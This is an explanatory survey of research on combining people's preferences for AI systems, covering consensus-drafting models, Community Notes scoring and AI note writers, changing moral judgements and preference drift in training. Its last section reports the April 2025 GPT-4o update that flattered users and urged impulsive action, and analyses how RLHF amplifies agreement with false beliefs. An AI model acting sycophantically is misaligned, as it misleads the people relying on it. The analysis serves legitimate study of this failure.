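People who dislike every option on a ballot can describe what they want, and a language model can draft options from their descriptions. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues tested this with small groups in the UK in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). Each member wrote a short opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower speed limits. DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla then drafted statements that the whole group might accept.

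### Choosing among 16 drafts

The language model received the question and the group's opinions and generated 16 candidate statements. A reward model then took one person's opinion and one candidate, and predicted how far that person would agree. Once every candidate had a score for every member, a welfare function combined the scores, and the group saw the candidate with the highest result. The function is

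$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \cdots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

where *n* is the number of people, *u*ᵢ is person *i*'s predicted agreement, and α sets how strongly the function penalises inequality. When α is 0, the result is the plain average. When α is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the geometric mean takes its place. As α grows, the result approaches the lowest score in the group, which is the maximin rule applied to individuals.

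Suppose three people's predicted agreement is 7, 6 and 2 for one statement and 4, 5 and 5 for another. With α = 3, the function scores the first statement by averaging 1/7², 1/6² and 1/2², which gives 0.0994, and then dividing 1 by the square root of that average, which gives 3.17.

| α | Statement with scores 7, 6, 2 | Statement with scores 4, 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 5.00 | 4.67 |
| 1 (geometric mean) | 4.38 | 4.64 |
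| 3 | 3.17 | 4.59 |
| Infinite (lowest score) | 2.00 | 4.00 |

The first statement wins only on the plain average. At the higher settings, the third person's low score outweighs the other two people's enthusiasm.

Bakker and colleagues assume for simplicity that different people's scores are comparable. As with maximin over groups, comparisons cannot support that assumption. If all of the third person's scores were 3 points higher, the reward model would fit the data equally well, but the first statement would win in every row of the table.

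### Two rounds of training data

No suitable training data existed, so the researchers collected their own in two rounds. In the first, they prompted the original Chinchilla model for statements, and participants rated each one from 1 to 7 for agreement and for quality. The researchers then fine-tuned Chinchilla on the statements with high quality ratings. They trained the reward model on pairs of statements that the same person had rated more than one point apart for agreement.

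In the second round, the fine-tuned model wrote the candidates, the reward model selected which ones to show, and new participants rated them. The researchers then retrained both models from the original Chinchilla on the 3,880 statements and 10,434 pairs from both rounds combined. Wolf and colleagues later also got their best results by keeping all the data and restarting from the original model. The second round improved the reward model's accuracy by only about 1%, and the researchers stopped there because more data would have been expensive.

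They chose which statements to imitate based on quality, ignoring agreement at that stage. This kept a range of political positions among the candidates, and they then used the welfare function to choose between them.

### How the groups responded

Groups preferred the final system's statements to those of the prompted models more than 70% of the time. The system also beat a version that wrote one statement without the selection step, though by a smaller margin. Participants preferred the best of its statements to the best opinion from another member of their group 65% of the time. This comparison is weak because people wrote those opinions to express their own views, not to win agreement.

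About half the questions divided the group at the start. In 40.8% of these cases, the full system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with, compared with 31.9% without the selection step.

Bakker and colleagues tested whether the statements reflected the particular opinions in a group or were popular simply because they were sensible and well written. They generated some statements from only three or four of a group's five opinions, without telling anyone. The people left out agreed with those statements less, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, but rated their quality about the same, so the statements did reflect the particular opinions in the group. The gap probably understates how much they did, because someone left out may have shared the views of someone included.

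Changing the welfare function made no reliable difference. The researchers compared statements chosen by the average, the product and the lowest score, and no rule's statements did better than the others' by that rule's own standard. They suggest that the average already favoured statements that dissenters could accept. The 16 candidates may also have been too alike for the choice of rule to matter, the same problem that Zhang and colleagues found when they drew several answers from one model.

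### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed the approach into a system called the Habermas Machine. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Their study had 5,734 participants in the UK.

The new system replaces the welfare function with an election. A reward model still predicts how much each member will agree with each of 16 candidate statements, but the system uses these predictions only to rank the candidates for each member. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later essay on the system, favors rankings because they need no common scale and because people gain less by exaggerating.

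The Schulze method then combines the rankings. It compares every pair of candidates by majority vote and also counts indirect victories. In the 23-voter example from Conitzer and colleagues, 12 voters prefer X to Y, 13 prefer Y to Z and 15 prefer Z to X. Y loses directly to X but has an indirect victory over X through Z. The strength of a chain of victories is the number of votes for its weakest victory, which is 13 here. That is more than the 12 votes for X over Y, so Y ranks above X. Y also ranks above Z, because its 13 direct votes outweigh the chain from Z through X to Y, which has a strength of 12, so Y wins.

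Tessler and colleagues chose this method because near-copies of a candidate do not affect the result, and a model that writes 16 drafts of the same statement is likely to produce some. In the earlier example where 55% of labellers rank A first, adding a clumsy copy of B makes B win under the Borda count, but A wins under the Schulze method with or without the copy. However, the Schulze method always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one, so a statement that three of five members rank first wins however much the other two dislike it. The minority therefore has to rely on other parts of the process.

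One of those parts is a round of written criticism. Participants usually met online in groups of five and spent about 15 minutes on each question:

1. Each member privately wrote an opinion of up to 200 words.
2. The system returned several statements, and the members ranked them.
3. Each member wrote a critique of the winning statement.
4. The system wrote revised statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques, and the members ranked these too.
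5. Each member chose between the winning statement from the first ranking and the winning revision.

In three groups of experiments with 1,692 participants in total, members chose the revision 64–68% of the time. People might favour a revision simply because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another test with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but the system produced some of the revised statements without receiving them. Participants gave higher rankings to the statements that used the critiques.

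The researchers also compared the system with human mediators. They recruited 75 groups of six, picked one member of each at random to write statements for the other five, and offered that person a bonus for winning. The other members preferred the system's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had no professional experience, and neither they nor the system received critiques, so the result does not show how the system would compare with a trained mediator running a full discussion.

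### Whether people moved, and which way

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side of a question and the share on the other, so a group that splits four to one scores 60 points. After using the system, groups scored about 8 points higher on average. In one experiment, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without mediation, and their agreement did not change.

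Minorities had a disproportionately large influence on the revised statements. The researchers converted opinions and statements into numerical vectors and estimated how much weight each side's opinions had in each statement. The minority made up 29% of a group on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the critiques shifted the text towards the minority's views.

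People's own views, however, shifted towards the majority on average. The majority grew in 29–32% of discussions and the minority in 20–26%. The process can therefore reduce the number of dissenters even when its statements give them extra weight. The researchers found no link between how far a group's statements leaned towards the majority and how far its members moved that way, so slanted statements probably do not explain the shift.

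They repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who discussed nine questions over three weeks. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change.

The fairness of the simulated election also depends on how well the reward model predicts each person's ranking. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* compares a poor prediction to a confusing ballot and warns that predictions may be worse for people who do not write in standard English. In the Habermas Machine, people rank several finalist statements themselves, which limits the damage from wrong predictions.

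### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes, which X launched as a pilot in 2021 when it was still Twitter, also rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears to everyone only if it appeals to raters with different viewpoints. *Birdwatch* (2022), which uses the programme's original name, describes the scoring method. It predicts rater *u*'s rating of note *n* as

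$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

The first term, μ, is raters' general tendency to call notes helpful, and *i*_u is how generous this rater is. The numbers *f*_u and *f*_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The algorithm infers this scale from who has agreed with whom, and in practice it runs roughly from the political left to the political right. If the rater and the note are on the same side, the product of the two numbers is positive and raises the predicted rating. The remaining term, *i*_n, is the note's score, which measures its helpfulness after allowing for generosity and viewpoint. Notes scoring 0.40 or above appear publicly, those at −0.08 or below count as unhelpful, and those in between need more ratings.

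For example, suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 have a viewpoint of +1, and μ and *i*_u add up to 0.35 for each of them. All 80 raters in the first group call one note helpful (a rating of 1), and all 20 in the second call it unhelpful (0). Those ratings fit exactly if *f*_n is −0.5 and *i*_n is 0.15. A second note also has 80% approval, but from 80% of each group. Its *f*_n is 0 and its *i*_n is 0.45, so only this note appears.

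The real algorithm also penalises large values, which strengthens this effect. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports a penalty of 0.15 for *i*_u and *i*_n but only 0.03 for the viewpoint numbers, so the algorithm attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where it can. The penalty also holds down the scores of notes with few ratings.

The score reflects only one kind of division. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X keeps viewpoints on a single scale to avoid fitting noise, and expects to add more dimensions as its data grow. Suppose the 80 raters who like a note live in cities, the 20 who dislike it live in rural areas, and both groups have the same mix of left and right. The algorithm would score the note at 0.45 and publish it, as a simple majority vote would.

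### Training note writers on the ratings

The ratings can also train a model to write notes. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed that both people and language models write notes, but that only people rate them. Their training method, reinforcement learning from community feedback, would use a reward model to predict how different types of rater would judge a draft. The scoring formula would turn those predictions into an expected *i*_n, which would be the reward. In the example above, this method would reward the second note, whereas ordinary RLHF on pooled labels would reward the first for its 80% approval.

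X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI writer from November to January and used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. They built the writer from existing models and did not train it on the ratings, so the test shows whether AI notes can appeal across divides but not whether the proposed training helps.

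Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was about the same among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Raters also found the AI notes better sourced and less argumentative. But they marked AI notes as unnecessary 36.6% of the time, compared with 25.7% for human notes, often because the writer had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim.

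A smaller share of the AI notes appeared publicly, 13% compared with 18% of human notes. This comparison is unfair to the AI writer, because X gave it access only to posts that enough users had already flagged, so its notes arrived later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes, 0.21 against 0.18.

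A later system does learn from the community's judgements. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Writer. Miller and Baxter's team at SpaceXAI, the company that runs Community Notes, built it and released it as open-source software. One of its two writing models had extra training on what raters had previously found helpful. Before submitting a draft, the system also compares it with its latest 100 successful and 100 failed notes, so feedback on earlier notes affects later ones even between training runs.

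In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those published, while using 22% of the ratings. It uses few ratings partly because it deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. Of the posts with a published note, 42% had notes only from AI writers and 30% had notes only from people. The operator reported these figures, which describe the whole system and so do not show how much the training on ratings contributed.

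### Bland agreement and hidden conflict

Rewarding broad agreement favours text that nobody minds. Li and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal, warning that a model trained only to maximise the predicted score would soon settle on "a safe, bland optimum". They suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or line of research. Miller and colleagues do not include variety in their design goals for the Community Writer, which are to follow the community's judgement, work quickly and save raters' time.

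The college assistant example shows how rewarding agreement could favor a bland answer. If richer and poorer students count equally as two sides, which is roughly how Community Notes scoring works, the three answers average 5.3, 6.8 and 5.5. Answer B, which has a single line about the grant, wins because it is acceptable to both sides, although it does little for the student who most needs the full guide.

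The evidence so far suggests that individual texts have substance. Outside judges found the Habermas Machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators', and Li and Bakker's AI notes were longer than human notes and cited more sources. But many informative notes can still share one tone and one idea of what needs correcting, and these comparisons would not detect that. A three-month study of one writer would also not show any loss of variety over many rounds.

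Notes that people agree on can also be wrong. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 97% of the Community Notes examined on Covid-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. But that study predates the AI writers, and Li and colleagues worry that models trained for high ratings could become good at writing persuasive but inaccurate notes.

The objection that these systems hide conflict has a better answer for consensus statements than for Community Notes. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can set out where people disagree, and that members may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion. This answer works as long as readers can tell what an endorsement means. Bakker and colleagues warn that someone could present a consensus statement as unanimous, though most of their own statements on divisive questions were not. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of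 the ACM, accepts the statistical results but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic debate. Tessler and colleagues concede that people who write privately to a mediator lose the chance to build such relationships.

Community Notes has no equivalent of a statement describing the disagreement. If a note divides raters, it stays hidden from ordinary readers, who cannot tell a disputed post from one that nobody has checked. Notes can also stay hidden because they have too few ratings. In Miller and colleagues' data, 54% of the undecided notes had fewer than ten, roughly the minimum for publication. The algorithm already calculates *f*_n for every note, so X could tell readers when a note has many ratings and only one side finds it helpful.

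## Asking the same people again: moral judgements that change

A published note or consensus statement reflects what people thought on the day they answered. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) gave the same people the same moral choices several times to see whether their answers would change. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patient descriptions covered eight features, including the years of life a transplant would add, years on the waiting list, number of child dependents and past violent crimes.

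Each session contained 60 choices. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the features and the two patients reordered at random each time so that people would not remember them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks, and 132 of these completed all five. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average.

### How often the answers changed

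For each repeated choice, the researchers found each person's most common answer and counted how often that person gave the other one. On average, this happened 6–20% of the time, depending on the choice. People were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. They changed their answers more often when the features were more evenly divided between the patients, when they weighed more features, and when they took longer to answer.

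The top of that range, 20%, is more than halfway to the rate expected from guessing. Someone who tossed a coin at each of six showings would depart from their own most common answer about 34% of the time, not 50%.

The measure also combines changes within a session, which lasted about 22 minutes, with changes between sessions. Keswani and colleagues looked for changes over days by fitting a separate model to each person's answers in each session and checking how often the models from two sessions agreed. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). People with steady answers tended to rely increasingly on the feature they cared about most, while those with the least steady answers kept changing how much each feature mattered to them.

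### What the changes did to trained models

The researchers then trained models to predict the choices. They compared the 147 people who were above the median on both measures of stability with the 153 who were below it on both. Neural networks each trained on one person's answers had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. A version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's pooled answers had a gap of only 5 points, but it predicted every group worse than the individual models did.

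Much of the 16-point gap would remain however often a developer retrained the model, because nobody can predict answers that vary at random. Training a model on one session and tracking its errors through later ones is a better test of whether it goes out of date. For the unstable group, errors rose significantly with the number of choices since training in three of four such tests. For models trained on the first session, the researchers' regression implies a rise of about 4 points between the 10th and 240th later choice, compared with about 2 points for the stable group. So most of the difficulty came from people who were hard to predict at any time, and the models going out of date added a little to it.

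### An error to average out or a view to respect

Keswani and colleagues ask which answer an AI system should follow when a person has given two different ones. The recorded choices of people who came to rely on fewer features would look the same whether they had grown tired and started taking shortcuts or had worked out what matters to them by making the choices. Their early answers represent them better in the first case, and their later answers do in the second.

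A developer should treat old data in opposite ways under the two explanations. Suppose someone answers the same question once in each of five sessions, and each answer matches their view at the time with probability 0.8. The developer can trust the latest answer or take the majority of all five.

| | Latest answer matches current view | Majority of five matches current view |
|---|---|---|
| The view never changed | 80% | 94% |
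| The view reversed before the last session | 80% | 15% |

If the variation is random error, old answers correct it. If the person has changed their mind, old answers outvote the new view.

Comparing answers within and between sessions can help distinguish random slips from changes of view. Random slips make two answers differ as often within a session as between sessions, while a change of view adds disagreement between sessions. Participants in the kidney study saw each repeated choice twice per session, so its data could support this comparison. But a lasting change may not come from careful thought, since a person who has learned to hurry will also answer differently from then on.

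The researchers conclude that developers need people's reasons as well as their choices. But the reasons people give can also be inaccurate. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. The ratings matched the choices worst among those with the steadiest answers, probably because they listed features they hardly used. The study also lasted only days, and its participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions. Transplant doctors might answer more consistently, and anyone's answers might change more over a year.

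### Standards that move as people see more

Sometimes there is a good reason to prefer the later judgement. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied nine industry practitioners using EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks on a language model's outputs. The practitioners graded outputs as good or bad, and the tool looked for checks that agreed with their grades. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered some of those criteria through the grading itself. The researchers call this criteria drift.

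Some participants went back and changed grades they had already given. Some criteria also depended on the particular outputs people had seen, so nobody could have listed them all in advance. Nine people are too few to show how common this is, but training in rounds keeps presenting labellers with new kinds of output, which is when criteria drift would occur. If labellers can return to their earlier comparisons and correct them, developers can replace the old labels instead of guessing how much weight to give them.

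People may also expect more of a system as it improves. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, analysed feedback from 50 people who watched agents learning three simple games and scored them continuously from −1 to 1. They suspected that people reward an agent for exploring at first but later mark it down for the same behaviour because by then they expect it to reach the goal. As evidence, they plotted the scores for clips of similar behaviour, which varied widely. The plots do not show when people gave each score, so random inconsistency could produce the same pattern.

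Their remedy is to compare clips only with others from the same five seconds. Ten clips in that window give 45 pairs, and two scores that differ by less than 5% of the scoring range count as a tie. If a viewer has become stricter, every score in the window falls, but their order stays the same. When the feedback was good, reward models trained on these pairs did better than models trained on the raw scores. Combining the reward models of many viewers gave more reliable results, and in the harder games agents trained this way outperformed those trained on an expert-designed reward.

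Ordinary RLHF comparisons are already protected against changes in a labeller's general strictness, because the labeller judges both outputs by the same standard on the same day. Drift makes old comparisons outdated only when it changes which output the labeller prefers, for instance when someone who used to prefer detail comes to prefer brevity.

### Answers with no preference behind them

Averaging and updating both assume that the person already had a view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that labellers sometimes have none. They draw on survey research from the 1960s onwards, which found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Such people answered to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and the researchers call their responses non-attitudes. In other cases, people care about the subject but construct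 a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, whose participants rated responses from 1 to 100, for non-attitudes and preferences constructed on the spot. Among 683 pairs of closely similar items rated by the same person, 136 had scores at least 15 points apart. In 44 of these, the prompt and response were identical. The researchers judged 25 of the 44 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

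The researchers chose the 44 cases for their inconsistency, so these numbers do not show that more than half of all PRISM ratings reflect no stable preference. They also classified the cases partly by content, treating a greeting as something nobody could have a stable preference about. The ratings were on a long scale, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete responses can be easier, especially when one is clearly better.

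The paper also examines PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. One person gave a rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, because the consistent raters scored prompts as about 13 points more harmful on average.

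Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may favour severe raters partly because of how the scale works. The people it removes may also be more permissive, in which case it acts as an aggregation rule. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting would improve a reward model.

### Giving old comparisons less weight

If preferences have changed, a simple remedy is to let old comparisons fade. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this with non-stationary DPO, which multiplies the ordinary DPO loss for each comparison *i* by a factor that shrinks with age:

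$$L = \sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\, L_{\mathrm{DPO},i}$$

*T* is the current round, *t*ᵢ is the round in which a labeller made comparison *i*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The newest comparisons come from round *T* − 1 and have a weight of 1. If γ is 0.9, a comparison five rounds older has a weight of 0.59. As γ approaches 1, the loss becomes ordinary DPO.

Suppose 80% of students prefer the essay answer for ten rounds, and then the share drops to 40% and stays there. If the developers pool equal numbers of comparisons from every round, the grant answer needs 31 more rounds to win a majority of the combined data. With γ at 0.9 it needs 11, and with γ at 0.7 it needs four. Faster adjustment leaves less data to learn from, because the total weight of the comparisons never exceeds ten rounds' worth at 0.9, or about 3.3 at 0.7, however long the project runs.

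Son and colleagues simulated drift by switching, suddenly or gradually, between the reward models that labelled the data, and by switching between the opinions of different groups. Their method clearly beat ordinary DPO when preferences drifted and matched it when they did not. They measured success against the newest preferences, so the outdated labels were wrong by design. They justify this on the grounds that present preferences matter most.

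The discount depends only on the feedback's age, so it is the same whether judgements changed because people changed their minds, because the labellers changed, or because the model influenced its users.

### Finding out why an answer changed

Developers can test for these causes before choosing a discount. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some items across sessions, rewording others, and changing the order of the options. Answers that change with the wording suggest a preference made up on the spot. In the kidney study, 12 of the 60 choices in each session were repeats, but Ghafouri and colleagues think repeating even a small subset of items would help. If returning labellers answer the control questions as before while the overall results shift, new labellers are the likely cause.

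The time people take to answer may add information with little extra effort. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, treat a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference. They prove that a simplified transformer cannot always infer a new person's preferences from choices alone, even with unlimited examples, and that adding response times removes the resulting bias. This proof applies to the simplified model. If people follow the Bradley-Terry model with known features, ordinary fitting can recover their preferences from enough varied choices. Response times are more useful when each person makes few comparisons, though a slow answer may only mean that someone was interrupted.

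When people act on a chatbot's advice, developers can ask them to rate it again afterwards. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that prompted people to rate a chatbot conversation soon after it ended, and again when an email on a related subject later appeared in their inbox. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average.

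Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. In interviews, participants said they had tried the advice or checked it elsewhere. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on a chatbot's answer, then learned that the policy had been repealed. In such a case the later judgement should replace the earlier one, because the person has learned something about the answer's quality that they could not see at first.

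The study is too small to establish how often this happens. The fall in trust only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), and the researchers tested several other ratings. The study also had no comparison group that rated conversations again without using the advice, so some high ratings might have fallen anyway.

### Errors after a preference switches

An assistant that works for one person can respond to a change in that person's preferences as soon as it makes a mistake. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) proves how much this matters in a model where an assistant acts in *T* rounds and the user's preferences switch at most *K* times. The assistant is always confident, so it never asks before acting.

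The proof uses only two actions and one switch. The user wants Coke until some random round and Sprite from then on, and the assistant can't tell from what it observes before acting when the switch occurs. Without feedback after acting, its best plan is to bring Coke for the first half of the rounds and Sprite for the second. On average this is wrong about a quarter of the time, so errors grow in proportion to the number of rounds, from about 25 in 100 rounds to 250 in 1,000.

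An assistant that accepts corrections updates its record when told it brought the wrong drink, so it makes at most one error per switch, however many rounds follow.

Liang and colleagues tested the idea with simulated users whose preferences changed halfway through. On household tasks after the change, an assistant that remembered preferences but took no corrections succeeded 35.7% of the time, compared with 44.8% for one with no memory, so an outdated memory was worse than none. With corrections, success rose to 68.3%. In a shopping test, memory without corrections still helped, raising success from 27.0% to 56.0%, and corrections raised it further to 66.9%.

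The guarantee requires the user to report every error truthfully and to reveal the right action. Real users make mistakes, which the paper lists as a limitation. Suppose a user's reaction is wrong one time in ten, and the assistant switches drinks after every complaint. It will bring the wrong drink in about 10% of rounds even if the user's taste never changes, so errors again grow with time. An assistant could wait for a second complaint before updating, but each real switch would then cause at least two errors. How cautious the assistant should be depends on whether mistaken complaints are more common than changes of mind.

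### When to keep old comparisons

Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping every old comparison, while non-stationary DPO gives older ones less weight and Liang and colleagues' assistant overwrites them. These approaches conflict as general advice, but each fits the assumptions of its own study. Wolf and colleagues used an artificial judge with a fixed standard, while Liang and colleagues simulated users whose standards changed so sharply that old records caused the assistant to make mistakes.

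Real labellers fall somewhere between the two, and the choice also depends on how much new data there is. Suppose each of *k* rounds contains *m* comparisons of the same two answers, and the true share of people who prefer the first answer moves by δ just before the newest round. For estimating the current share *p*, pooling every round gives a smaller expected squared error than using the newest round alone if

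$$\delta^2 < \frac{k}{k-1}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{m}$$

With four rounds, evenly divided opinion and 10 comparisons on the question per round, old comparisons help as long as opinion has shifted by less than about 18 percentage points. With 1,000 comparisons per round, the limit is about 1.8 points. Wolf and colleagues had no drift and only one comparison per instruction in each round, both of which favoured keeping all the comparisons.

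Even when developers can distinguish a change in people's judgements from sampling error, they may not want to follow it. The right treatment depends on what caused the change.

| Likely cause | Evidence for it | Treatment of old comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Control answers vary as much within a session as between sessions | Keep at full weight |
| Fatigue or shortcuts | Answers become hasty late on and recover after a rest | Keep, and give the hasty ones less weight |
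| A considered change of view | The new answer lasts, and the person stands by it when shown both | Replace or discount on that kind of question |
| New facts about the output | The person has used or checked the advice | Replace with the later judgement |
| Different labellers | Returning labellers answer as before | Keep, and set each group's weight openly |
| No settled preference | Answers vary with the wording, or nothing in the content could matter to the person | Leave out both old and new |

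A single discount for the whole dataset cannot satisfy these rules. Labellers might come to prefer shorter answers while their views on dangerous requests stay the same, and a global γ of 0.9 would discount both sets of comparisons equally. Developers could instead use the control answers to set a separate discount for each kind of question. They would need to store the date and a labeller ID with every comparison, and to keep old comparisons even at zero weight in case a change turns out to be temporary.

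## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: when user approval becomes the signal

The model itself can also change people's feedback, and training on users' approval rewards it for doing so. In the best-known case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means putting what people want to hear ahead of truth or good judgement.

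OpenAI explained the withdrawal in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and described the training and testing in more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI trains each update with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the responses. The weights on these signals act as an aggregation rule because they set how much user approval counts relative to the other signals. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed the use of memory and added fresher data. OpenAI had tested these changes separately, and each had looked beneficial.

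The combined model then went through three checks of its general behaviour.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | Staff who spent time talking to the model | Some found it slightly "off", and some worried about its tone and style |

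None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The test results were good, but a few testers were uneasy. OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check on this change because thumbs ratings were both part of the new training signal and one of the measures of success. A model that had learned to please raters would probably pass.

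By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time.

### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI established that the update was noticeably more sycophantic, that training had included the new signal, and that its tests had missed the problem. It was less sure of the cause. In its first post, OpenAI said without qualification that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it called its explanation an "early assessment" and said each of the changes "may have played a part". It believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in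 check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

To find out how much the thumbs signal contributed, OpenAI would need to train the same update without it and compare the two models. Neither post reports such a test or gives the signal's weight.

The episode shows only part of the feedback loop that worries researchers. In the full loop, users reward agreement, a new signal gives their approval more weight, the next version agrees more, and its users' ratings train the version after that. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and did not report training a later model on users' ratings of it. The evidence that sycophancy can build up over several rounds comes from theory and simulations.

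### How a preference for agreement grows in training

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Suppose a share *p* of the starting policy's responses agree with the belief and the rest correct it. Because the best policy under the RLHF objective reweights responses by e^(*r*/β), the share that agree changes by

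$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

where *m*₁ is the average of e^(*r*/β) over the agreeing responses and *m*₀ is its average over the correcting ones. As in the first section, β is the weight of the KL penalty. Agreement increases exactly when *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀. The change is small when *p* is close to 0, so a model that almost never endorses a false belief is partly protected.

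For example, a student might tell the college assistant that a Pell Grant has to be paid back, which is normally false. The starting policy agrees 20% of the time. The main reward signal scores a correction 1.0 higher than agreement, while a signal learned from users' ratings scores agreement 2.0 higher. If the users' signal has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, agreement has an advantage of 2*w* − (1 − *w*), or 3*w* − 1. With β = 0.1, the best policy behaves as follows.

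| Weight on users' ratings | Score advantage of agreeing | Responses that agree after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 8% |
| 0.4 | +0.2 | 65% |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | 97% |

With these invented numbers, raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.4 turns a model that usually corrects the student into one that usually agrees. The example illustrates how a modest change in weights could produce the sudden shift that OpenAI suspected.

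A second round can make the problem worse. If developers keep the weight at 0.4 and continue training from the new policy, the same score advantage applies again and agreement rises from 65% to 93%. Restarting from the original policy prevents this only if the feedback stays the same. If users who have grown used to agreement widen the gap in their ratings from 2.0 to 2.5, agreement reaches 93% even after a restart.

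The preference for agreement can come from the comparisons themselves. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the labellers' choices, the reward model scores agreeing responses higher than corrections on average when the average log-odds of choosing agreement is positive. A few strong preferences for correction can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. For example, if labellers choose the agreeing response 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 5% in the tenth, the average log-odds is −0.11 and corrections score higher on average.

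Recruiting labellers from opposing groups does not necessarily cancel this bias because, as Shapira and colleagues point out, it favours whatever view the prompt expresses. Responses that please conservatives can win on conservative prompts and those that please liberals on liberal ones, so a reward model can learn to reward agreement even from balanced data.

The researchers conjecture, but do not test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response, since people may favour answers that match their own mistakes. In ChatGPT, thumbs ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts.

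It does test public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Optimising harder, by picking the highest-scoring response from a larger set, increased agreement with the error on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

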